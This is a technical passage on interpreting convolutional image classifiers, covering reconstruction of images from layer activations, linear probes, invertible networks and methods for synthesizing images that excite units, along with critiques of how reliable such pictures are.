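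These differences grew with depth. In a 16-layer VGG network, reconstructions of a spoonbill from the last group of convolutions varied slightly in the position of the legs. In a reconstruction from a fully connected layer, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph. Reconstructions from the last three convolutional layers all resembled those from AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, although VGG has many more layers before that point.

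### Training a network to predict the image

Instead of searching anew for each photograph, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to turn codes into images. Each layer of AlexNet got its own decoder *f*, which trained on ImageNet photographs to minimize the average squared pixel error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-f(\Phi(x))\rVert^2$$

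The best possible *f* returns the average of all the photographs with the given code, weighted by how common they are. The average has a blue sky if the sky is blue in all those photographs, and it is blurred where the position of an edge varies among them. Blur therefore indicates which details the code doesn't determine, though a real decoder also adds some blur.

Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked much like the photographs, but gradually lost fine detail with depth. The error roughly doubled from CONV5, the last convolutional layer, to FC6, the first fully connected one. Even reconstructions from FC8, the class scores, had the right colors and showed large objects in roughly the right places.

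The jump at FC6 comes mostly from training the network to classify, though the layer is also smaller, with 4,096 numbers where CONV5 has 9,216 after pooling. To test the effect of size, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders, networks of the same design in which AlexNet's weights could also change to improve the reconstruction. These recovered the photograph almost perfectly from CONV5 and did much better than the original AlexNet from the fully connected layers, so a layer the size of FC6 can hold much more of the image than FC6 does in AlexNet.

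The autoencoders produced their best reconstructions from CONV4 and quite poor ones from CONV1, which is strange because CONV4 can't contain anything about the image that CONV1 lacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the decoders for later layers, which are deeper, learned more about what photographs look like. The reconstruction error therefore partly measures the decoder.

A decoder can also add details it learned from photographs. The same method worked on HOG, a hand-designed description of the edges in a grayscale image. HOG contains no color, but the decoder often colored grass, sky and sea correctly. The color in the FC8 reconstructions might therefore come from the decoder rather than from AlexNet.

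To test whether the color in the reconstructions came from the class scores or from the decoder's training, they recolored a photograph of a red apple green and blue. The reconstructions from FC8 changed color to match. A decoder relying only on the apples in its training data would not have produced a blue one, so the color must have come from the class scores. Recoloring the apple also affected the network's predictions. When they kept only the five highest scores and set the rest to zero, the reconstruction got much worse, while removing those five made little difference, so most of the information about the image was in the scores for unlikely classes.

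Replacing every nonzero activation in FC6 with the same number barely changed the reconstruction, so nearly all the recoverable information was in which units were active. The autoencoders, by contrast, were very sensitive to such changes.

### Why the two methods gave different pictures

For AlexNet's upper layers, the search gave fairly sharp images with the wrong colors and positions, while the decoder gave blurred images with roughly the right colors and positions. The search compares codes, so its image can have the wrong color if that changes the code only a little. The decoder is trained by comparing pixels, and a large area of the wrong color adds a lot to its error, so it learns to use even faint traces of color in the code.

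The search also covers every possible image, including many that no camera would produce, while the decoder learns only from photographs. Photographs with similar codes may usually have similar colors, even if a synthetic image with different colors would match a given code just as well.

The collage of flamingos is therefore evidence of invariance, because it shows a change to the image that hardly affects the class scores. It is poor evidence of what can be recovered about the original photograph from those scores. The decoder's blurred picture shows this well, at least for typical photographs, but it doesn't show the different images that could have produced the scores. If an edge could be in either of two places, the average shows a faint edge in both, and a viewer can't tell this from a single soft edge. Mahendran and Vedaldi make a similar argument for producing several reconstructions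 to study ambiguity.

### Sharp images and generated detail

A decoder that samples one possible image, instead of averaging all the possible ones, can produce sharp pictures from any layer. It fills in any detail that the layer's activations don't determine, so a sharp picture no longer shows that the layer kept the detail.

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, used a model that generates an image one pixel at a time, drawing each pixel at random from a distribution that depends on the code and the pixels already drawn. Generating several images from the same code shows which features stay the same and which vary.

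They tried this on small classifiers with two convolutional layers. For CIFAR-10 photographs, images drawn from the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the original. Those from the second layer differed in fine detail, and those from the fully connected layer differed much more but kept the colors and general structure of objects. For handwritten digits, the images kept the style and slant of the original even when drawn from only the ten class scores. That classifier was 99.6% accurate, so recognizing the digits did not require discarding style.

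The model also assigns a probability to the true image, which gives a lower bound on how much information about the image the code contains:

$$I(x;h)\;\ge\; H(x)+\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(x\mid h)]$$

Here *h* is the code, *H*(*x*) is the uncertainty about the image before seeing the code, and *p*(*x*|*h*) is the probability the model assigns to the true image, given the code. By this measure, the network lost by far the most information between the two convolutional layers, although the drawn images changed most at the fully connected layer. Nash and colleagues suggest that people may be bad at judging visual information by eye. Precise pixel values take a lot of information to specify, but viewers hardly notice when they change.

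Newer methods start from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, took one that had already learned to make realistic pictures and trained an added network to steer it with a classifier's last feature map. One of their classifiers was ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They generated 10,000 images and ran them back through ConvNeXt:

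| Source of the generated images | Similarity of feature maps | Label in top 5 | Label ranked first | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full feature map | 0.61 | 94% | 76% | 7.14 |
| Each channel averaged over all positions | 0.18 | 42% | 18% | 31.01 |
| Class name given as text | not reported | 92% | 71% | about 29 |

The similarity is a cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The label is ConvNeXt's top prediction for the original photograph or, in the last row, the class named in the text. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better. It measures realism, regardless of whether a picture resembles its original.

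The 94% is weak evidence that the images match their originals in more than class, since the class name alone gives 92%. A picture of a different toucan would pass the same test. The similarity of 0.61 is better evidence, and the side-by-side pictures also show closely matching layouts and colors.

The middle row shows that failing to recover information from a layer doesn't prove the layer lacks it. ConvNeXt computes its class scores from the channel averages, so the averages fully determine the label. Yet only 18% of the images generated from them had the right label, because the generator didn't make full use of the information in the averages.

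*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks. The first uses the code to predict the average image and how the possible images vary around it. The second starts from a random draw from that prediction and moves it step by step toward a realistic image, using the code at every step. On ConvNeXt, the resulting images had an FID of 4.19, compared with 8.74 for FeatInv retrained in the same setup. Their PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy for which higher is better, was 20.78 decibels, compared with 15.17 for FeatInv. The main text doesn't identify the inverted layer, so these results can't be included in a layer-by-layer comparison.

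Their results also show that a sharper image can have a larger pixel error. If the second network takes only one large step, it returns approximately the average image. This blurry image had an FID of 50.75 but a PSNR of 21.87. The sharp version looks far more like a photograph, yet its squared pixel error is nearly 30% larger, because realistic detail in the wrong place adds more error than a blur. In the four-number example, the average row always has a squared error of 9, while a random draw has an error of 0 if it is right and 36 if it is wrong, or 18 on average.

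Perera and colleagues drew five images from each code and averaged the scores. Comparing such draws is the simplest way to find details the generator added. If a dog's collar is red in one draw and blue in the next, the code didn't determine its color. Agreement between draws is weaker evidence that the code did determine a detail, because a generator trained on images where grass is nearly always green will produce green grass in every draw, even from a code without color. To rule that out, one can change the photograph and check whether the draws change with it, as the decoder's output did with the blue apple.

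### Reading the class from each layer

Classifying a photograph takes much less information than reconstructing it. Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's features so heavily that the squared error of images reconstructed from them rose about two and a half times, but the network's accuracy fell only 0.8 percentage points, from 86.4%. Researchers use a simpler tool than a decoder to track information about the class through the layers.

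A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes one layer's activations *h* as its input and learns to predict the label:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Training the probe changes only *W* and *b*, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The probe can only compute weighted sums of the layer's activations, so it succeeds only if the layer already represents the classes in a way that such sums can separate.

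Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a probe on the output of each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks. This table gives the share of validation photographs that the probes labeled wrongly:

| Channels in the stage | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The class becomes easier to extract at almost every block, although the layers add no information about it. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that a layer can't contain more information about the class than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio illustrate how information can become easier to extract without increasing by comparing a picture of a lion with the same file printed as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information,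 but people can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each channel over all positions. This discards the layout, which puts probes on early layers at a disadvantage. An early layer may contain edges that form a wheel, but the average measures only the amount of edge. Later stages also have more channels, which gives their probes more inputs. These differences don't explain the whole trend, because the error fell from 77% to 51% within a stage where the grid and the number of channels stay the same. This steady improvement fits the idea that residual blocks refine a shared set of features.

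A probe's success also doesn't prove that training produced the information the probe uses. In a small digit classifier with random weights, the probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. Random filters followed by ReLU make digits easier to separate, so probe results from a trained network are more informative when compared with the same test on an untrained one.

Some distinctions can be recovered from earlier layers than others. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, found that classifiers rarely confuse natural things with manufactured ones. When they sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes by similarity, over 98% of the errors were between classes in the same one of these two groups. They then trained linear classifiers on AlexNet's layers and scored them by group, so that mistaking one breed of dog for another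 still counted as correct for "dog". The early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the output layer, but separating individual classes took deeper layers.

High scores for broad groups would prove little on their own, because telling two groups apart is easier than telling a thousand classes apart. The comparison with the output layer is more informative, since it shows that the later layers improved the scores only a little for broad groups but a lot for single classes. An early layer could separate many natural things from manufactured ones using colors and textures typical of outdoor scenes, without representing "animal" as such.

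AlexNet learned the distinctions in the same order. After one pass through the training images, it separated the main groups. It began to separate subgroups in the second pass, and by the end of training most of its remaining mistakes were between classes in the same narrow group. Based on this, Alsallakh and colleagues added branches during training that made the early layers sort images into a few broad groups and later layers into more, then removed the branches afterward. Top-5 error fell from 19.6% to 13.0%.

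Later layers usually allowed more accurate classification, but not always. For simple classes such as "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar", a classifier trained on intermediate layers of GoogLeNet, a deeper network, was more accurate than GoogLeNet's own output. The later layers evidently made these classes harder to recognize.

### Classifying without discarding anything

In AlexNet, the image is harder to recover from deeper layers, while the class is easier to read. A common explanation is that a network recognizes objects by gradually discarding everything irrelevant to the class. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) tested whether this discarding is necessary by building i-RevNet, a classifier that can't discard anything until its final step.

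Each block splits its input into two halves, *a* and *b*, and outputs *b* and *a* + *F*(*b*), where *F* is a short series of convolutions. Computing *F*(*b*) again and subtracting it from the second output undoes the block. If *a* is 5, *b* is 2 and *F* multiplies by 3, the output is 2 and 11, and 11 − 6 gives back the 5. This works even if *F* destroys information, as ReLU does, because the block outputs *b* unchanged. To shrink the grid without losing information, the network moves the four values in each 2×2 block into four separate channels. It averages over positions and computes the class scores only after the last block.

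| Network | ImageNet error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.7% | 26 million |
| i-RevNet, wider | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, same size throughout | 26.7% | 29 million |

Discarding detail layer by layer is therefore not necessary for good classification, though matching ResNet-50 took about seven times as many parameters. In the smaller i-RevNet, running the blocks backward recovered photographs with a relative error of about three in a million. Linear classifiers trained on its layers were still more accurate at deeper layers, much as they were for a ResNet. Nearest-neighbor classifiers, which give an image the label of the image with the most similar code, also improved with depth. The network was bringing the codes of same-class images closer together without making them identical.

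A network can keep information in a form that is hard to recover. For a typical photograph, Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the final code responds to small changes in the image. Of the 150,528 independent directions in which the pixels can change, 10,000 accounted for 97% of the total squared response. Changes in the remaining directions barely affect the code, although the exact inverse can still recover them. A search that accepts a mismatch of several percent would probably miss them, making it look as if the network had discarded them. Some of the detail missing from reconstructions of ordinary networks may also still be present in the code, though pooling and ReLU do destroy information in those networks.

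The i-RevNet also shows that a layer can contain more information than classification requires. Its final feature maps contained the whole photograph, but about 200 combinations of the averaged final features were enough for nearly full accuracy on a task with 100 classes.

An ordinary ResNet-50 can also contain information it doesn't use. It computes 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of 2,048 channel averages, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the averages can change without affecting any score. A probe or decoder can read information in those directions as easily as in the others, so its success can't show that the network uses that information. The recolored apple is better evidence of use, because changing the color also affected the predictions. When experimenters can't change information so cleanly in the photograph, they can instead alter or remove activations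 inside the network and see whether the output changes.

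## Images synthesized to excite a unit

Feature inversion changes the pixels of an image until a whole layer's activations match a photograph's. The same kind of search can aim at a single unit, with no photograph to match. It starts from random noise and keeps changing the pixels in whatever direction raises the unit's activation. The resulting picture is a feature visualization. If *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation on an image *x*, the search tries to find

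$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,\bigl[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\bigr]$$

The penalty *R* and its weight λ work as they do in feature inversion. Each step of gradient ascent moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the quantity in brackets:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\bigr]$$

Here η is the step size.

A first-layer filter computes a weighted sum of pixels, so its gradient is the filter itself. Without a penalty, each step adds a faint copy of the filter to the image. The vertical-edge filter from the worked examples soon turns noise into a dark stripe beside a bright one. As long as both edge maps respond, each step for the corner filter adds the sum of the two edge filters, which is the pattern the deconvnet traced. More contrast always increases the activation, so the search would never end unless something limited the pixel values.

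Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method under the name activation maximization. They wanted an alternative to dataset examples, because it is unclear how many examples to keep and what the examples have in common. They trained networks with three layers and no convolutions on 28×28 images of digits or 12×12 patches of photographs. After every step of the search, they rescaled the image so that its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, equaled the average for the training images. They ran the search from nine random images for each unit, and to their surprise, most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. When they fed each unit's pattern to the other units, it mostly excited only the unit it was made for.

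For a convolutional layer, the target can be a unit's activation at one position or the total over its feature map. Each copy of the pattern adds to the total, so pictures that maximize it often look like tiles. For a class, maximizing the score before softmax usually gives better pictures than maximizing the probability. The standard explanation is that optimization can raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes. If two classes have scores of 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second score to −1 raises this to 0.98 without adding any evidence for the first class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) give this explanation in *Feature Visualization*, but suspect that softmax may simply be harder to optimize through.

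Synthesized images can separate the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them in photographs. A photograph that excites a dog detector may also contain a lawn, whereas an image synthesized from noise should gain only what raises the detector's activation.

### Why the plain search produces noise

In a deep convolutional network, the unpenalized search usually produces a fine speckle that the unit responds to strongly but a person can't interpret. The corner filter shows one source of this speckle. Three of the nine numbers in its pattern are zero, so the gradient never changes the corresponding pixels, and they keep their random starting values.

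A second source of the speckle is the number of pixels. A color image 224 pixels square holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit's activation depends on each of them with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the activation then adds about 15 to it, although nobody would notice the change in the image. The speckle is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images that a network mislabels because of slight alterations.

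Strides and pooling also leave a pattern of their own. Take a row of seven pixels and a filter with weights 1 1 1 and a stride of 2. It fits in three positions, and neighboring positions share a pixel. If the target is the sum of the three outputs, the gradient is:

```
first position      1  1  1
second position           1  1  1
third position                  1  1  1

gradient            1  1  2  1  2  1  1
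```

Gradient ascent produces stripes even though the filter has none, because some pixels count twice in the gradient. In two dimensions, the result is a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues think such patterns are an important part of the problem, though they say nobody fully understands the noise.

### Smoothness, shifts and frequencies

The most direct remedy is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did for feature inversion. With squared differences, the noisy row 0 1 0 1 0 1 has a penalty of 5, while the row 0 0 0 1 1 1, which has a single sharp edge, has a penalty of 1. As in the inversions, the penalty also blurs edges, including ones the unit may respond to. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, does slightly better. Yosinski and colleagues combined several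 such penalties in 2015 and got clearer pictures than earlier versions of the method had.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. In the striped example, a shift of one pixel moves the 2s onto the pixels that had 1s. Over many steps, each pixel away from the ends receives an average of 1.5, and the stripes disappear. A pattern that works only in exact alignment with the network's grid can't build up, but a dog's eye can, because it is still recognizable after a shift of one pixel. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

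Olah and colleagues also changed what the search adjusts, optimizing waves instead of pixels. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Photographs have much more energy in coarse waves than in fine ones, so the researchers scaled the waves so that all frequencies would have equal energy in a typical photograph. If *z* is the adjustable number for one wave and *w* its scale, the wave's strength in the image is *wz*. A plain gradient step changes *z* in proportion to *w*, and therefore changes the image in proportion to *w*², so a wave with a tenth of the scale grows a hundred times more slowly.

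Unlike a penalty, this scaling doesn't rule anything out. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently points toward it, and the image with the highest activation remains the same. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the scaling only speeds up the search or also changes its result. The scaling made the pictures look much better, and adding random shifts improved them further.

### Learned priors and sets of images

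A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a generator network can produce. The search adjusts the generator's input, which the generator turns into pixels. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used this method in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) to produce pictures that look almost real. As with sharp reconstructions, some of the detail may come from the generator rather than the unit.

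Olah and colleagues rank regularization methods by how strongly they constrain the search for an image. An unconstrained search produces speckle that never occurs in photographs, while a search restricted to photographs returns dataset examples, complete with incidental content such as lawns. Learned priors are close to the photograph end of this scale, so they bring back some of the misleading correlations that synthesis was supposed to remove.

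None of these constraints helps if a unit responds to several different things, because the search normally returns a single picture. Olah and colleagues therefore synthesized several at once and rewarded them for being different. For each picture they computed a table of how strongly every pair of channels in a layer respond together:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_{p} h_i(p)\,h_j(p)$$

where *h*ᵢ(*p*) is the activation of channel *i* at position *p*. Adding over positions discards the layout, so two pictures with the same textures in different places have similar tables. The search then maximizes the unit's activation on all the pictures while keeping their tables dissimilar.

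The single picture synthesized for one unit had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. In the diverse set for the same unit, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the common element seemed to be fur. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur. Another unit's diverse set showed cats, foxes and cars, with no obvious common element. A drawback of rewarding difference is that it can add unrelated details, such as eyes, just to make the pictures differ.

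Some units respond to several unrelated things, which suggests that a single unit may be the wrong thing to visualize. Olah and colleagues also made pictures for combinations of units. Adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a black-and-white mosaic. Random combinations often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units did. This agrees with what Bau and colleagues found when they rotated a layer.

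### The layers of InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues used these methods on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of the work, describes the result as a sequence: the network detects edges first, then textures, patterns, parts and objects. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every channel from layers 3a to 5b and gives a less tidy account:

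| Layer | What the pictures appear to show |
|---|---|
| 3a, 3b | Textures, more complex in 3b but still very local |
| 4a | Complex patterns and some parts of objects, such as dogs' eyes |
| 4b | Clearer parts, sometimes with context, such as trees in front of sky and ground |
| 4c | Wheels, houses, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | Particular kinds of animal snout; also units that respond to unrelated things |
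| 4e | Particular animal species; also textures such as ice cream and cauliflower |
| 5a | Candles, balls, traffic lights, in pictures that are harder to interpret |
| 5b | Mostly "nonsensical collages" |

Textures still appear in 4e, where one unit responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros. The sequence does not continue in 5b. Its units may not correspond to anything a person would name, or the method may fail at that depth, and the pictures alone can't show which. Olah and colleagues advise checking the deeper units against diverse sets and dataset examples.

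*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes a similar progression in MobileNet, a small convolutional network. It reports edges and fine textures in layers 1 to 3, honeycombs, grids and spirals in layers 5 to 8, and fur, eyes and flower-like shapes in layers 9 to 12. These names also come from people looking at pictures, so the paper extends the finding to a second network without testing it more strictly.

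Class pictures synthesized for MobileNet contain many copies of the same ladybug or butterfly, which has been interpreted as a sign that the network relies on local features. A simpler explanation may be that the pictures are optimized for a high class score. When a network averages each channel over all positions before scoring the classes, each additional copy raises the score.

### Newer methods: MACO and VITAL

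The 2017 method works less well on later and deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a vision transformer, and found that the pictures had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases, a choice they made because people recognize objects mainly from phase. The constraint replaces the penalty, so there is no λ to set, and the search needs only random crops and a little added noise.

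Other networks recognized MACO's pictures more often than those from the 2017 method. VGG-16 gave the intended label to 90% of the MACO class pictures that Fel and colleagues made for a ResNet, compared with 20% for the 2017 method. FID, a measure of realism for which lower is better, fell only from 318 to 313 for the same ResNet.

In one study, 174 people judged which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would excite a class unit more. People who had first seen MACO's pictures for the unit did better than those who had seen pictures from the 2017 method, who did not do significantly better than people who had seen no pictures.

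The picture that excites a unit most is not the most realistic one. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise on one transformer, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but FID worsened from 208 to 325. MACO's fixed magnitudes can also hide what a unit responds to. If a unit responds best to fine, regular stripes, the picture needs nearly all its energy in a few waves, and MACO can't draw that. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing some features may require an unnatural spectrum.

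*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs from that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 photograph patches that excite it most.

VITAL compares distributions by sorting. Here is one channel with four positions and two reference images:

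```
reference A          0  10   0   2      sorted   0  0  2  10
reference B          2   2   8   0      sorted   0  2  2   8
average of sorted                                0  1  2   9

synthetic image      6   2   8   5
target by rank       2   0   9   1
```

The largest activation in the synthetic image gets the largest average as its target, the second largest gets the second largest average, and so on. The loss is the mean squared difference, here (16 + 4 + 1 + 16)/4 = 9.25, which VITAL sums over channels and layers. Sorting ignores position, so the object can appear anywhere, but a channel with one strong response per photograph can't have forty in the synthetic image, which removes the repeated copies.

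For units inside the network, VITAL first multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit under study. Bird beaks often appear near grass, so channels that respond to grass are active in many of the reference images for a beak detector. The weighting is meant to keep grass out of the synthesized image.

Görgün and colleagues made pictures of all the ImageNet classes for a ResNet-50. They then checked whether the network itself gave each picture the intended label, and whether CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did so too:

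| Images | Labeled correctly by ResNet-50 | Labeled correctly by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% | not reported |

DeepInversion, an earlier method for making class pictures, also matches feature statistics. The CLIP column is the most informative because none of the methods used CLIP to make the pictures. FID is biased toward VITAL because Görgün and colleagues computed it from the same kind of features that VITAL matches.

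The low figures for the older methods may partly reflect how these tests were set up, since MACO also did worse in them than in Fel and colleagues' tests. In Fel and colleagues' tests, six other networks correctly labeled between 82% and 97% of the MACO pictures made for a ResNet. Here, a different ResNet recognized only 29% of the MACO pictures made for it, and 2% when the pictures were larger.

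In the first of two user studies, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name, rated how well pictures of inner units matched the photograph patches that most excite those units, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL received about ten times as many high ratings as the other methods in both rating tasks. The descriptions of its pictures were also closer in meaning to the true class names, as measured by a program. The free descriptions are the best evidence because people weren't told what they were supposed to see. The ratings for inner units are weaker evidence because VITAL uses such patches as references, so its pictures are likely to resemble them.

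The second study used the task with two partly covered copies of a photograph. Its 42 participants answered correctly for inner units 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 method. For class units, the figures were 100%, 92.9% and 90.5%. If each participant answered once per method for the class units, VITAL led MACO by three answers. Even the 2017 method scored about 90%, so the task left little room for improvement.

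VITAL's pictures depend heavily on the reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues mixed 20 photographs from other classes into the reference set, ResNet-50 still gave 99.9% of the pictures the intended label, but CLIP's figure fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. When the references were chosen regardless of class or activation, the pictures became incoherent. As with a learned prior, a viewer therefore has to ask how much of the picture comes from the unit. For an inner unit, the picture also has the limits of dataset examples, because it imitates the patches that activate the unit most strongly.

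Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, changed the direction of each step instead of the objective. The ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU completely or not at all. Their version lets part of the signal through when the unit is near its threshold. Ten steps toward "ostrich" in a ResNet-50 added recognizable necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches, with no penalty term in the objective. Ten steps along the ordinary gradient added mostly noise. This suggests that some of the noise comes from the abrupt switching of ReLUs, and not only from leaving the search unconstrained. But the starting photographs supplied natural colors and backgrounds, which a search from random noise doesn't have.

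### Do real photographs activate the same units?

A synthetic image can excite a unit strongly and still do so in a different way from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check for this. They used the 2017 method to make a picture for each class unit of InceptionV1, ran it through the network, and compared its activations at every layer with those of real photographs of the class. Their measure was the rank correlation *r*, which they rescaled:

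$$s=\frac{r_{\text{synthetic, same class}}-r_{\text{different classes}}}{r_{\text{same class}}-r_{\text{different classes}}}$$

The value of *s* is 1 if a synthetic cat resembles real cats as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an airplane does. If the correlation is 0.5 between two real cats, 0.3 between a real cat and an airplane, and 0.32 between the synthetic cat and a real one, then *s* is (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

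*s* was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may have different edges and colors from a photograph, but the low values extend into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. They conclude that these pictures do not explain how the network processes photographs. The rise is only mildly reassuring, because similar activations in a late layer can come from different activations in earlier layers.

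Missing backgrounds may explain part of the gap. Photographs of airplanes resemble one another partly because they contain sky, so a synthetic airplane without sky would resemble them less even if it showed exactly what the unit responds to. This seems unlikely to account for values near 0 across so many layers. The check also covered only class units, where the correct answer is known, so it doesn't directly test the pictures of inner channels, which are the basis for the sequence from textures to objects.

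Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the check on every new method, but neither Fel and colleagues nor Görgün and colleagues report doing so. VITAL would probably score better than the 2017 method, because it matches activations to those of real images in several layers. But since this is so similar to what the check measures, a good score would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that had not optimized for it. It would be fairer to test VITAL on layers it did not match.

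Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations don't reflect its behavior on photographs.

### What a maximum leaves open

Even a perfect search would find only the image where a unit's activation is highest. To see how little this implies about other images, take an image with a single pixel of brightness *x*, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two units that compute *x* and *x*¹⁰:

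| Brightness | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| *x*¹⁰ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.349 | 1 |

Both units have the same minimum activation, on black, and the same maximum, on white, so their feature visualizations are identical. On mid-gray, the first unit's activation is 0.5 and the second's is about 0.001. At a brightness of 0.6, the first is closer to its maximum and the second to its minimum, so the visualization doesn't even show which of the two a unit's activation is closer to.

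Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose someone knows exactly which images give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Guessing the midpoint between the two activations for every other image is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no prediction rule based only on these facts can guarantee a smaller error.

The proof uses a more extreme pair than *x* and *x*¹⁰. One function stays at 0 until 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. The other climbs steadily to 1 by 0.5 and stays there. At 0.5 they give 0 and 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions never decrease, consist of straight pieces, and can be computed by a neural network, so knowing that a unit has these properties doesn't reduce this error. Knowing that a function is convex (never curves downward) could at best halve the guaranteed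 error.

Prediction is possible under much stronger assumptions. A constant function is trivial to predict, and the two extreme points of a straight line in one variable determine every value between them. A known limit on steepness can also help if it is low enough. In the example, a limit of 1 rules out *x*¹⁰, which has a slope of 10 at its maximum, and leaves *x* as the only candidate.

With two pixels *p* and *q*, the images that maximize and minimize a function don't determine its response to other images, even if the function is known to be linear. The functions *p* and 1 − *q* both reach 1 when *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, and both reach 0 in the opposite case, but when both pixels are white, *p* gives 1 and 1 − *q* gives 0. This ambiguity depends on how the search limits the image. Under Erhan and colleagues' limit on the norm, the best image for a linear unit is proportional to its filter,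 so it shows the relative weight of each pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization can make prediction possible for such functions, but units above the first layer of a ReLU network are generally not linear.

The theorem guarantees that for every unit whose activation varies, another unit could exist with the same extremes and different behavior, but not that training ever produces one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn, and leave open how often this happens. In experiments, people who see synthetic images predict better than chance which of two photographs excites a unit more, so some trained units behave roughly as their pictures suggest. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a viewer cannot know in advance which units those are.

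The two sides disagree less about how to use the pictures. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and recommended combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues endorse feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise always using real examples as well. In the case of the fur unit, the synthetic pictures suggested the hypothesis that it responded to fur and not to dogs' heads, and the photograph of the spoon was evidence for this hypothesis.

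## Testing the layer-by-layer account with altered images

In the standard account, layers assemble edges into parts and parts into whole objects. We can test this account without looking inside a network. If the last layers detect objects by how their parts fit together, the label should depend on an object's overall shape. A picture with a cat's outline but the wrong fur should still get the label "cat", and a picture of a cat cut into pieces and reassembled in the wrong order should not.

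### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called this the shape hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. The rival texture hypothesis is that networks recognize objects mainly by surface patterns such as fur.

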